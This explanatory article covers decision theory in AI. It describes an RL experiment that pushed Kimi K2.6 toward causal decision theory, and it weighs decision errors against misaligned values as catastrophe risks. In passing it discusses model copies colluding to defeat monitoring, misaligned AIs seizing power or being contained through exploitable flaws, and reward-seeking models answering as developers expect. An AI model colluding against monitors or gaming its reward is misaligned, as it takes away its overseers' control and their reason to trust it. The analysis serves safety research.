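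### Training Kimi K2.6 against copies of itself

One of the benchmark's developers has said that they built it partly to notice if a future kind of training pushed models towards CDT by accident. In August 2026, researchers deliberately produced that effect in Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as described in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*.

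The researchers used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces many answers, a rule scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. They wrote 32 short scenarios. Each was a disguised prisoner's dilemma in which the model faced another instance of itself reading the same text. In one, two stallholders at a one-day fair must each choose whether to hold their price or slash it. Kimi reliably recognised the problem even though the scenarios avoided words such as "prisoner", "defect" and "twin".

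At each step, Kimi gave 16 answers to every scenario, and the researchers scored them against each other. A defecting answer always scores higher than a cooperating one, by about 1.13 points with the standard payoffs, however many of the others cooperate.

At the first training step, Kimi reasoned that slashing prices at the fair pays more whatever the other stall does. It then reasoned that an identical model would reach the same conclusion, and chose to hold its price. After 70 steps, training had converged on defection.

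The researchers then asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, and it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before. On the benchmark's 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT and 2 moved the other way, a net switch of about 32 per cent of the EDT-only answers. Of those 24, only 3 involved a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, 7 involved a predictor, and most of the rest involved several parties, so the effect had spread well beyond the cases Kimi trained on.

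Whether Kimi expressed the new opinion depended on how the question was worded. Before training, it never agreed that cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma against a twin is irrational, but afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 attempts. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, however, it answered no every time, before and after training.

The researchers also asked two other models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which decision theory is correct, and each named FDT 100 times out of 100. When Kimi didn't favour CDT, it also mostly preferred FDT or updateless theories to EDT. The untrained tendency of these models is therefore towards the theories that grew out of the Singularity Institute's work, not just towards one-boxing.

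The researchers think companies are very unlikely to train a model on problems that mirror this one. Training with several agents on ordinary tasks might have a similar effect, and companies might do far more of it, but the pressure towards CDT could be much weaker and noisier. Later training might also easily reverse the change. The researchers chose a design that would make the effect easy to observe, and they have no good estimate of its size in commercial training. They suggest that one team try to produce the effect in a more realistic setting while another tries to prevent it.

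Readers disagreed about whether the result showed a fault in the training method. Kimi's average score fell during training because everyone defects at the end. One reader compared the drop to brain damage. Another replied that this kind of training improves a model against opponents whose behaviour stays fixed, and that Kimi had improved by that measure. Some readers who like functional decision theory thought it would probably recommend defecting in this set-up too. The training rewards only answers that beat the group's average, so cooperation by the whole group earns no reinforcement.

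### Why reward can favour causal behaviour

The theory behind the experiment comes from a proof about agents that learn the value of each act from experience, published in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021).

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box with probability p, and the predictor knows p but not the individual choice. One box holds 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty. Taking both boxes always adds 5. The averages are

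One box: 10p

Both boxes: 10p + 5

Whole policy: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But the agent compares acts, and at any given p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. It therefore learns to take both boxes more often, which lowers p, until it always takes both and earns only 5.

Bell and colleagues prove that such an agent can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, one where no other act would earn more while the policy stays the same. Always taking one box is not ratifiable, because taking the second box as well on a rare occasion would earn 15 instead of 10.

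The theorem has limits that matter for AI. It applies only to agents that keep trying every act and end up with accurate estimates. An agent that stopped exploring while still taking one box might never discover the extra 5, and could keep taking one box. Some agents never settle on a policy. A ratifiable policy can also be the best one. If Death has predicted how likely a traveller is to be in each of two cities, the only ratifiable policy is to choose between them with equal probability, and no other policy does better.

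The result also depends on what the predictor forecasts. If it forecasts each choice with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't evade it by randomising, ordinary learning leads to one-boxing. At 90 per cent accuracy, taking one box would earn 9 on average and taking both would earn 6, and the agent would see that difference in its rewards. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI, because a program can choose at random while others who know its code can still work out the probabilities.

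They left open whether the theorem extends to the methods developers use to train language models, which adjust the probabilities of answers directly. A participant in the discussion of the Kimi experiment argued that it does. Suppose the reward is 10p, minus 1 if the model takes one box, where p is the model's probability of taking one box. All the answers in a group come from the same weights, so they share the same p, and the answers that take both boxes score higher. Training reinforces those answers, and p falls. Kimi's move to defection follows the same pattern.

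### From causal behaviour to causal beliefs

A model that learns to defect in training could still reason differently elsewhere, but Alex Mallen of Redwood Research has argued that models that seek reward are likely to keep reasoning causally outside training. In *Fitness-Seekers*, he describes the classic case of such a model as an AI that chooses whatever brings the most reward in its current training episode. Anders, who wrote a related forecast with Mallen's help, considers this the most likely kind of reward-seeker in the near future and thinks training with several agents makes this kind more likely.

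A reader on Redwood Research's blog summarised the case that standard training encourages CDT. Given its policy, a model picks its action at random, so the action is correlated with things around it only through its effects. The reader doubted that this reveals a deep connection with CDT, because if the trainers gave two copies the same random numbers, the copies would always choose alike and would learn to cooperate.

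That example suggests that developers have considerable control. They could also reward a team of copies for its total score, which would reinforce mutual cooperation. Companies have a commercial reason to do this because they want their agents to work well together. One participant in the Kimi discussion expected this incentive to produce nothing better than Son-of-CDT. Another thought that a model trained to cooperate with copies would move towards FDT or EDT, because it already associates those theories with cooperating.

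Oesterheld (2019) found that when an agent tries to maximise its score from an overseer, its behaviour depends on both its own decision theory and the one the overseer uses to judge its actions. For example, if an AI judge sees a model take one box, concludes that the box is probably full, and gives a high score on that basis, the model learns to take one box.

Other kinds of learner avoid the problem by evaluating policies instead of acts. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee et al., 2026) presents an agent that judges each option by its worst result across a set of hypotheses. The agent picked the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem. So far the design handles only small problems with a single repeated choice, which are much simpler than the problems a language model handles.

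It is hard to measure whether current models seek reward at all. OpenAI has found that telling a model what its grader prefers is an unreliable test, because models can treat claims in their instructions as possibly false. It instead trains two copies of a model on invented documents that imply opposite grader preferences, then measures how far each copy's behaviour follows them. Models could likewise discount the setup of Newcomb's problem if the experimenter only tells them that a perfect predictor has filled the boxes, which would spoil it as a test of decision theory.

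### When answers and actions differ

The theory predicts that reward will push models towards causal behaviour, yet stronger models increasingly endorse the opposite. In the discussion of *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, one reader saw only two explanations. Either commercial training doesn't yet reward causal behaviour much, or models are learning to act on one theory while endorsing another. The benchmark developer favoured the first and took it as a sign that companies aren't yet doing much of the relevant training. The reader asked for a benchmark of actual decisions to settle the question, and predicted that leading models would mostly choose as FDT recommends.

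Existing behavioural experiments don't settle which decision theory current models follow. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, several models cooperated only with players similar to themselves, which is hard to explain under causal decision theory (CDT) unless the models also cared about the other player's score. Cooperation rates in repeated dilemmas are weaker evidence, because an agent following CDT can cooperate there to protect its reputation.

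A model's behavior in negotiations is just as ambiguous. A model that rejects an offer of $1 out of $10 might be following a policy meant to influence proposers, or it might be imitating the many people who reject such offers.

Experiments with threats would need a more careful design, because a single payment fits both theories. A causal agent pays when a threat is credible enough, and a functional agent also pays if too many extorters would ignore its policy. An experimenter would have to keep the threat equally credible and vary only whether the extorter had first predicted the model's response. A causal agent would pay in both conditions, whereas a functional agent would refuse an extorter who had made an accurate prediction. A model trained never to give in to extortion would refuse in both conditions, so the experimenter couldn't infer its decision theory from its refusal.

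Bell and colleagues cite reports that human drivers already bully self-driving cars they know to be cautious, which is a mild form of exploitation. Suppose a manufacturer tested caution by randomly choosing whether its cars drove carefully or assertively each day. Other drivers wouldn't know which day it was and would treat the cars alike, so caution would look good in the test. But once drivers knew that every car was cautious, they would cut in more often, and journeys would take longer. An agent that learned only from comparing its own acts would miss this effect, even if it held no view about Newcomb's problem.

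### What carries over to a stronger system

The two kinds of evidence have different implications for a much more powerful AI. A model that states a preference for FDT knows the arguments and tends to side with them, but it might not refuse a $100 million demand or be able to tell which other systems share its algorithm. In the Kimi experiment, 70 steps of training changed many of the stated preferences, and a future system may go through far more training, of kinds that nobody has tried yet.

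Behaviour in experiments is more direct evidence, but the stakes in them are imaginary and the model often recognises the puzzle. A stronger model would probably recognise it more often, and might give the answer it expected its developers to want. It might also face rivals that could actually predict its choices, a situation few experiments reproduce.

It is also unclear which result developers should hope for. The Kimi researchers note that causal reasoning might hinder scheming copies, but might also lead a company's own agents to fight over territory. A company can't judge which of these risks it faces until it knows how its model acts towards its own copies.

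## Decision errors compared with misaligned values as a source of catastrophe

Even a developer that knew exactly how its model makes decisions would have to weigh the danger of a bad decision procedure against the more familiar danger of wrong goals. An AI with the wrong goals could take power from people and use the world's resources for something they would find worthless. A bad decision theory causes harm only in certain situations and against certain opponents, so it might seem the smaller danger.

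Comparing decision errors with misaligned values requires a common measure. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that he often thinks of existential risk as the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost, without a sharp line between moderate and enormous losses. That measure suits decision errors because they could cause a vast loss even if nobody died, for example if an AI handed a tenth of everything to an extorter.

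### Four factors behind the expected loss

For an AI with good values, the expected loss from decision errors is roughly

M × E × N × S

M is the chance that the AI meets a capable predictor, extorter or rival. E is the chance that its original procedure would err in that encounter. N is the chance that neither the AI nor its developers fix the procedure first, and S is the share of the future's value that would be lost because of the error.

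Nobody has measured any of these factors. The numbers below are invented, only to show how each factor affects the expected loss. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.5 per cent, when all four factors are at their middle values. The last two columns show the expected loss when one factor moves to its low or high value and the others stay in the middle.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Loss at low | Loss at high |
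|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets a capable opponent (M) | 1% | 50% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| Procedure would err (E) | 5% | 20% | 50% | 0.125% | 1.25% |
| No repair in time (N) | 10% | 25% | 60% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Share of value lost (S) | 1% | 20% | 100% | 0.025% | 2.5% |

Doubling any factor doubles the result, so the factor with the widest range of plausible values matters most. Here that is the share of value lost, which changes the result by a factor of 100. The chance of meeting a capable opponent changes it by a factor of 90 and can lower the loss further than any other factor can.

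Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a powerful AI has a 10 per cent chance of having bad goals, and that if it does, it would destroy 90 per cent of the future's value. The expected loss is 9 per cent, which is 18 times the middle estimate for decision errors. Raising any one factor to its high value still leaves the estimate for decision errors below 9 per cent. Raising all four gives 27 per cent, and lowering all four gives one part in two million. So decision errors could be the larger danger, but only if several of the factors are high at once.

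One factor, S, could exceed its range in the table. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that if nobody prevents threats, the future could end up worse than nothing, which would put S above 100 per cent. With the other factors at their middle values, S would have to reach 360 per cent to match the 9 per cent loss from bad goals. The error would have to leave a future about two and a half times as bad as a good one would have been good.

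Multiplying average values can also mislead, because the factors depend on each other. Suppose that half of possible futures have one dominant AI, which has a 2 per cent chance of meeting a capable opponent and a 10 per cent chance of failing to repair itself in time. The other half have several competing AIs, and the chances are 98 and 40 per cent. The averages are still 50 and 25 per cent, but nearly all the encounters happen in the futures where repair is less likely, so the expected loss rises from 0.5 to about 0.8 per cent.

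A better decision theory would not remove all of the expected loss, because two AIs can commit to incompatible demands under any of the theories. If replacing CDT lowered the chance of error from 20 to 15 per cent, the expected loss would fall by only an eighth of a percentage point.

### Good and bad values with sound and flawed procedures

| | Sound procedure | Flawed procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned values | The AI protects what people care about, though bargaining can still fail | The AI may give away resources or start fights that nobody wanted |
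| Misaligned values | The AI pursues bad goals effectively | People may be able to exploit the AI, or may suffer in its conflicts |

Most alignment work tries to give an AI good values. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* explains that good values don't guarantee an AI will avoid conflict. An AI could try to do what its overseers want and still end up in a conflict that none of them would endorse on reflection. Its developers might have locked in a design that can't make believable commitments or prove what it knows. It might have unintentionally corrupted its overseers' preferences. Or a disaster might have left nobody able to correct its misunderstanding of what its overseers wanted.

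It isn't clear that people should want a misaligned AI to have a sound decision procedure. Such an AI would be harder to stop if it resisted extortion, struck good bargains and cooperated with its own copies. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that making AIs better at cooperating could also help them collude against people. Research on decision theory is therefore safest when it helps aligned AIs more than misaligned ones, which is hard to arrange if the results are public.

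An aligned AI would normally be far better than a misaligned one, whatever decision procedure it used. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo imagines an exception in which an AI with our values gets into fights with other value systems across the universe or beyond it. "We'd wish we built a paperclip maximizer instead," he writes, referring to the standard example of an AI with worthless goals.

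His remark holds only if the fights would be very likely or very bad. Suppose a good future is worth 100 and a future of nothing but paperclips is worth 0. If a fight would leave a future worth −100, the aligned AI is better unless the chance of a fight is above 50 per cent. If it would leave one worth −900, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. The comparison also assumes that a paperclip maximizer's enemies would have no reason to harm anything people care about. That seems likely for extortion, since an extorter would threaten paperclips, but less likely for a war fought near people.

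### How good values become hostages

An extorter can threaten only what its victim cares about. Baumann points out in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that an AI that has learned human preferences and controls valuable resources gives other AIs a reason to threaten the worst violations of those preferences, such as killing people. The extorter may have nothing against these people. It would leave them alone if the AI did not care about them.

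Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, which MacAskill co-wrote, gives the example of Bob, who cares a great deal about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can therefore threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources. If he refuses, the animals suffer, and if he agrees, Alice uses the resources for things he considers worthless. Either way, the world is probably worse by his standards than it would have been without Alice.

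An aligned AI is at a further disadvantage if its values stop it from making threats. Forethought notes that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

The losses could be greater still if some parties did carry out their threats. On many moral views, bad things count for more than good ones, and some terrible things may also take far fewer resources to produce than anything that would make up for them. Suppose, using an invented figure, that a unit of resources spent on carrying out threats does 30 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. If 2 per cent of all resources went on threats and the rest were spent well, there would be 98 units of good and 60 of harm, leaving a net 38. If just over 3 per cent went on threats, the harm would cancel out all the good.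 On views that weigh good and bad equally, a small share of resources spent this way would matter little.

A legal system that banned such threats would help, but Forethought doubts that every party would agree to one or that it would last. MacAskill and his co-author, Fin Moorhouse, say they haven't studied threats closely. They add that people have written little about the subject publicly, partly because spreading knowledge of it might make threats more common.

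Several aligned AIs might be no safer than one. Baumann observes that a death threat against one member of a family puts pressure on all the relatives who want that person to live. Similarly, a single threat against a city could extract payments from every AI that cared about its inhabitants. The AIs could share the cost, but the extorter would also expect more from the group than from any one of them.

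These cases make the choice of decision procedure more important, but they don't show which one is best. An AI that pays extorters encourages more threats, while one that refuses leaves hostages in the hands of any extorter who makes threats despite its policy.

### Whether a flaw in a misaligned AI would protect people

Stephen Casper's *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* considers whether people could use a powerful AI's flaws against it. Its "Achilles heel" hypothesis is that an extremely successful AI, even a superintelligent one, may have a lasting weakness that makes it choose badly in situations an adversary arranges. Such a weakness must be something that design or training can introduce. It must also persist over time and cause failures in unusual situations, while doing little or no harm to ordinary performance.

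CDT meets the last condition well, because the theories agree about most everyday choices. Casper also suggests how developers could train an AI to follow CDT. In Newcomb's problem, an AI that learns only from what it wins will find that taking one box pays better. An AI that also compares its winnings with what the other choice would have brought will always find that taking both boxes would have paid $1,000 more than taking one, and will learn to take both.

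If people have a copy of a misaligned AI that follows causal decision theory, and can predict its choices, they could drain the resources it needs to do harm. They could sell it boxes that lose it money on average, or make threats that it would pay to avoid.

Casper gives two reasons to doubt that this would contain a powerful AI. First, the AI would have to follow the rules of the game, and one strong enough to be dangerous might break them and take the money from both boxes. Second, the AI accepts a bad bet only because it expects a reward, so people could often get the same behaviour by offering it a real one. A real reward would cost them more than a trick, but it would also work on an AI without the flaw.

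The weakness also might not last. Casper expects an AI to notice many such flaws, including CDT's, when it chooses how to design a successor, although the successor a CDT agent would design, Son-of-CDT, would keep some of CDT's weaknesses. An AI that had read about its flaw would find it easier to remove. Casper marks three of the nine weaknesses he reviews as having potential for containment, and neither CDT nor EDT is among them.

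One of the three is a belief that the AI may be living in a simulation whose operators will switch it off if it misbehaves. Suppose an AI thinks this is 90 per cent likely. Behaving well is worth 80 to it, while seizing power is worth 100 if its world is real and nothing if it isn't. Seizing power is worth only 10 on average, so it behaves. But if it wanted as many paperclips as possible and valued power at 10,000, seizing power would be worth 1,000 on average. The belief therefore mainly restrains AIs whose desires are easy to satisfy, and it may fade if no operator intervenes.

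If people could exploit a flaw in a misaligned AI's decision theory, so could everyone else. An AI that gave in to any committed extorter might lose its resources to an even more ruthless system. The flaw would protect people most when they were the only ones able to predict the AI, for instance because they had kept its weights secret.

A misaligned AI that bargained badly could also start wars with other AIs, with people caught in them. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks preventing conflict may be worthwhile even if alignment fails, because some conflicts could lead to outcomes worse than extinction. It suggests that rough changes to an AI's training might keep the AI from becoming spiteful or risk-seeking, if made before it learns to behave well merely to get through training. DiGiovanni also calls such work a "plan B" in the discussion below *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions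 about game / decision theory*. Developers who couldn't give an AI the right goals might still make dangerous commitments less attractive to it.

### The estimates on record

Four people have given brief judgements of how much these dangers matter. None of them calculated a product like the one above, but each judgement depends largely on one of that product's factors.

| | Judgement | Main factor | Powerful AIs assumed |
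|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Cohen | Above 99% chance that an aligned causal superintelligence succeeds | M is close to zero | One |
| Eli Tyre | An exotic failure mode, much less urgent than AI takeover | N is small | Number not stated |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Bargaining might matter more than value alignment | S is very large | Many, perhaps including distant ones |
| Anthony DiGiovanni | Capable agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict | E is small but not negligible | Several that become powerful at about the same time |

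Cohen's figure, from the 2018 discussion with Yudkowsky, applies only to an AI that is already aligned. It does not measure how hard alignment is, and Cohen agreed with MIRI that it is very hard. He wanted researchers to move from decision theory to problems he thought more likely to prevent success, such as getting an AI to pursue goals about the outside world.

His argument relies on the first superintelligence gaining a decisive advantage over any challenger. He added that even a more limited AI would count as a success only if it could keep challengers from ever arising. Once developers knew how to achieve that, he argued, a better decision theory would bring no further gain. This second step is partly true by definition, because an AI that failed to prevent rivals would not count as a success. It also does not address how much value a successful AI might lose. Such an AI could secure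 the Earth and later concede most of what it wanted elsewhere to a tougher bargainer.

In an online discussion of why the Singularity Institute had given decision theory such priority, Eli Tyre said that keeping AIs from seizing power was much more urgent. He thought an AI able to modify itself might well fix its flawed decision theory before being extorted, though he accepted that there could be catastrophic possibilities. Tyre didn't say how many powerful AIs he expected, but his argument would work with several, as long as each had time to repair itself before a capable opponent arrived. The argument is weakest against opponents who copied or modelled the AI before the repair.

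Another participant in that discussion answered that decision theory is very important for how the future goes and is relevant to some of the earliest risks from misaligned AI. The participant added that when safety staff at AI companies raise the subject, they are usually asking whether copies of a model would collude to defeat monitoring. That risk comes from bad values, and a better decision procedure makes it worse.

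Kokotajlo wrote in 2019 that he would not be surprised if solving bargaining turned out to be more important than value alignment, because the stakes are so high. By September 2020 he thought commitment races were among the most important things to think about. But he did not claim that disastrous commitments were the default outcome.

He has a possible answer to Cohen's argument from decisive advantage. His concern is greatest if AIs can bargain with parties they will never meet, by reasoning about each other. An AI with no rivals on Earth might then still face many elsewhere. An AI that follows causal decision theory would mostly ignore this kind of bargaining, so the worry applies more to AIs that follow other theories. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions a more ordinary possibility, war between separate civilisations that do meet.

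DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will likely avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but he says so in an essay arguing that others are too confident of this. He is most concerned about cases where several AIs are racing to establish themselves and have to bargain early. When a reader suggested leaving such problems to the AIs, he replied that skill at other tasks doesn't imply skill at these. He added that knowing the default level of risk would help developers judge how cautiously to deploy even an AI that was trying to do what they wanted. He takes much the same view in his 2026 research agenda.

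Cohen disagrees with Kokotajlo and DiGiovanni, who both worry about bargaining, largely because they assume different numbers of powerful agents. A single dominant AI's remaining opponents are its developers, anyone else who could predict it before it took control, and perhaps distant civilisations. With many AIs, the number of encounters grows quickly. If each pair of AIs has an independent 1 per cent chance of a disastrous clash, then among ten AIs, which form 45 pairs, the chance of at least one clash is about 36 per cent.

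If two of ten AIs fought, they would usually destroy less than if they were the only two, and the other eight could punish aggressors or enforce agreements. Having many AIs could therefore make an encounter more likely while putting a smaller share of value at risk in each one. The most dangerous number may be quite small, because a few AIs could have a serious fight without enough others to keep the peace.
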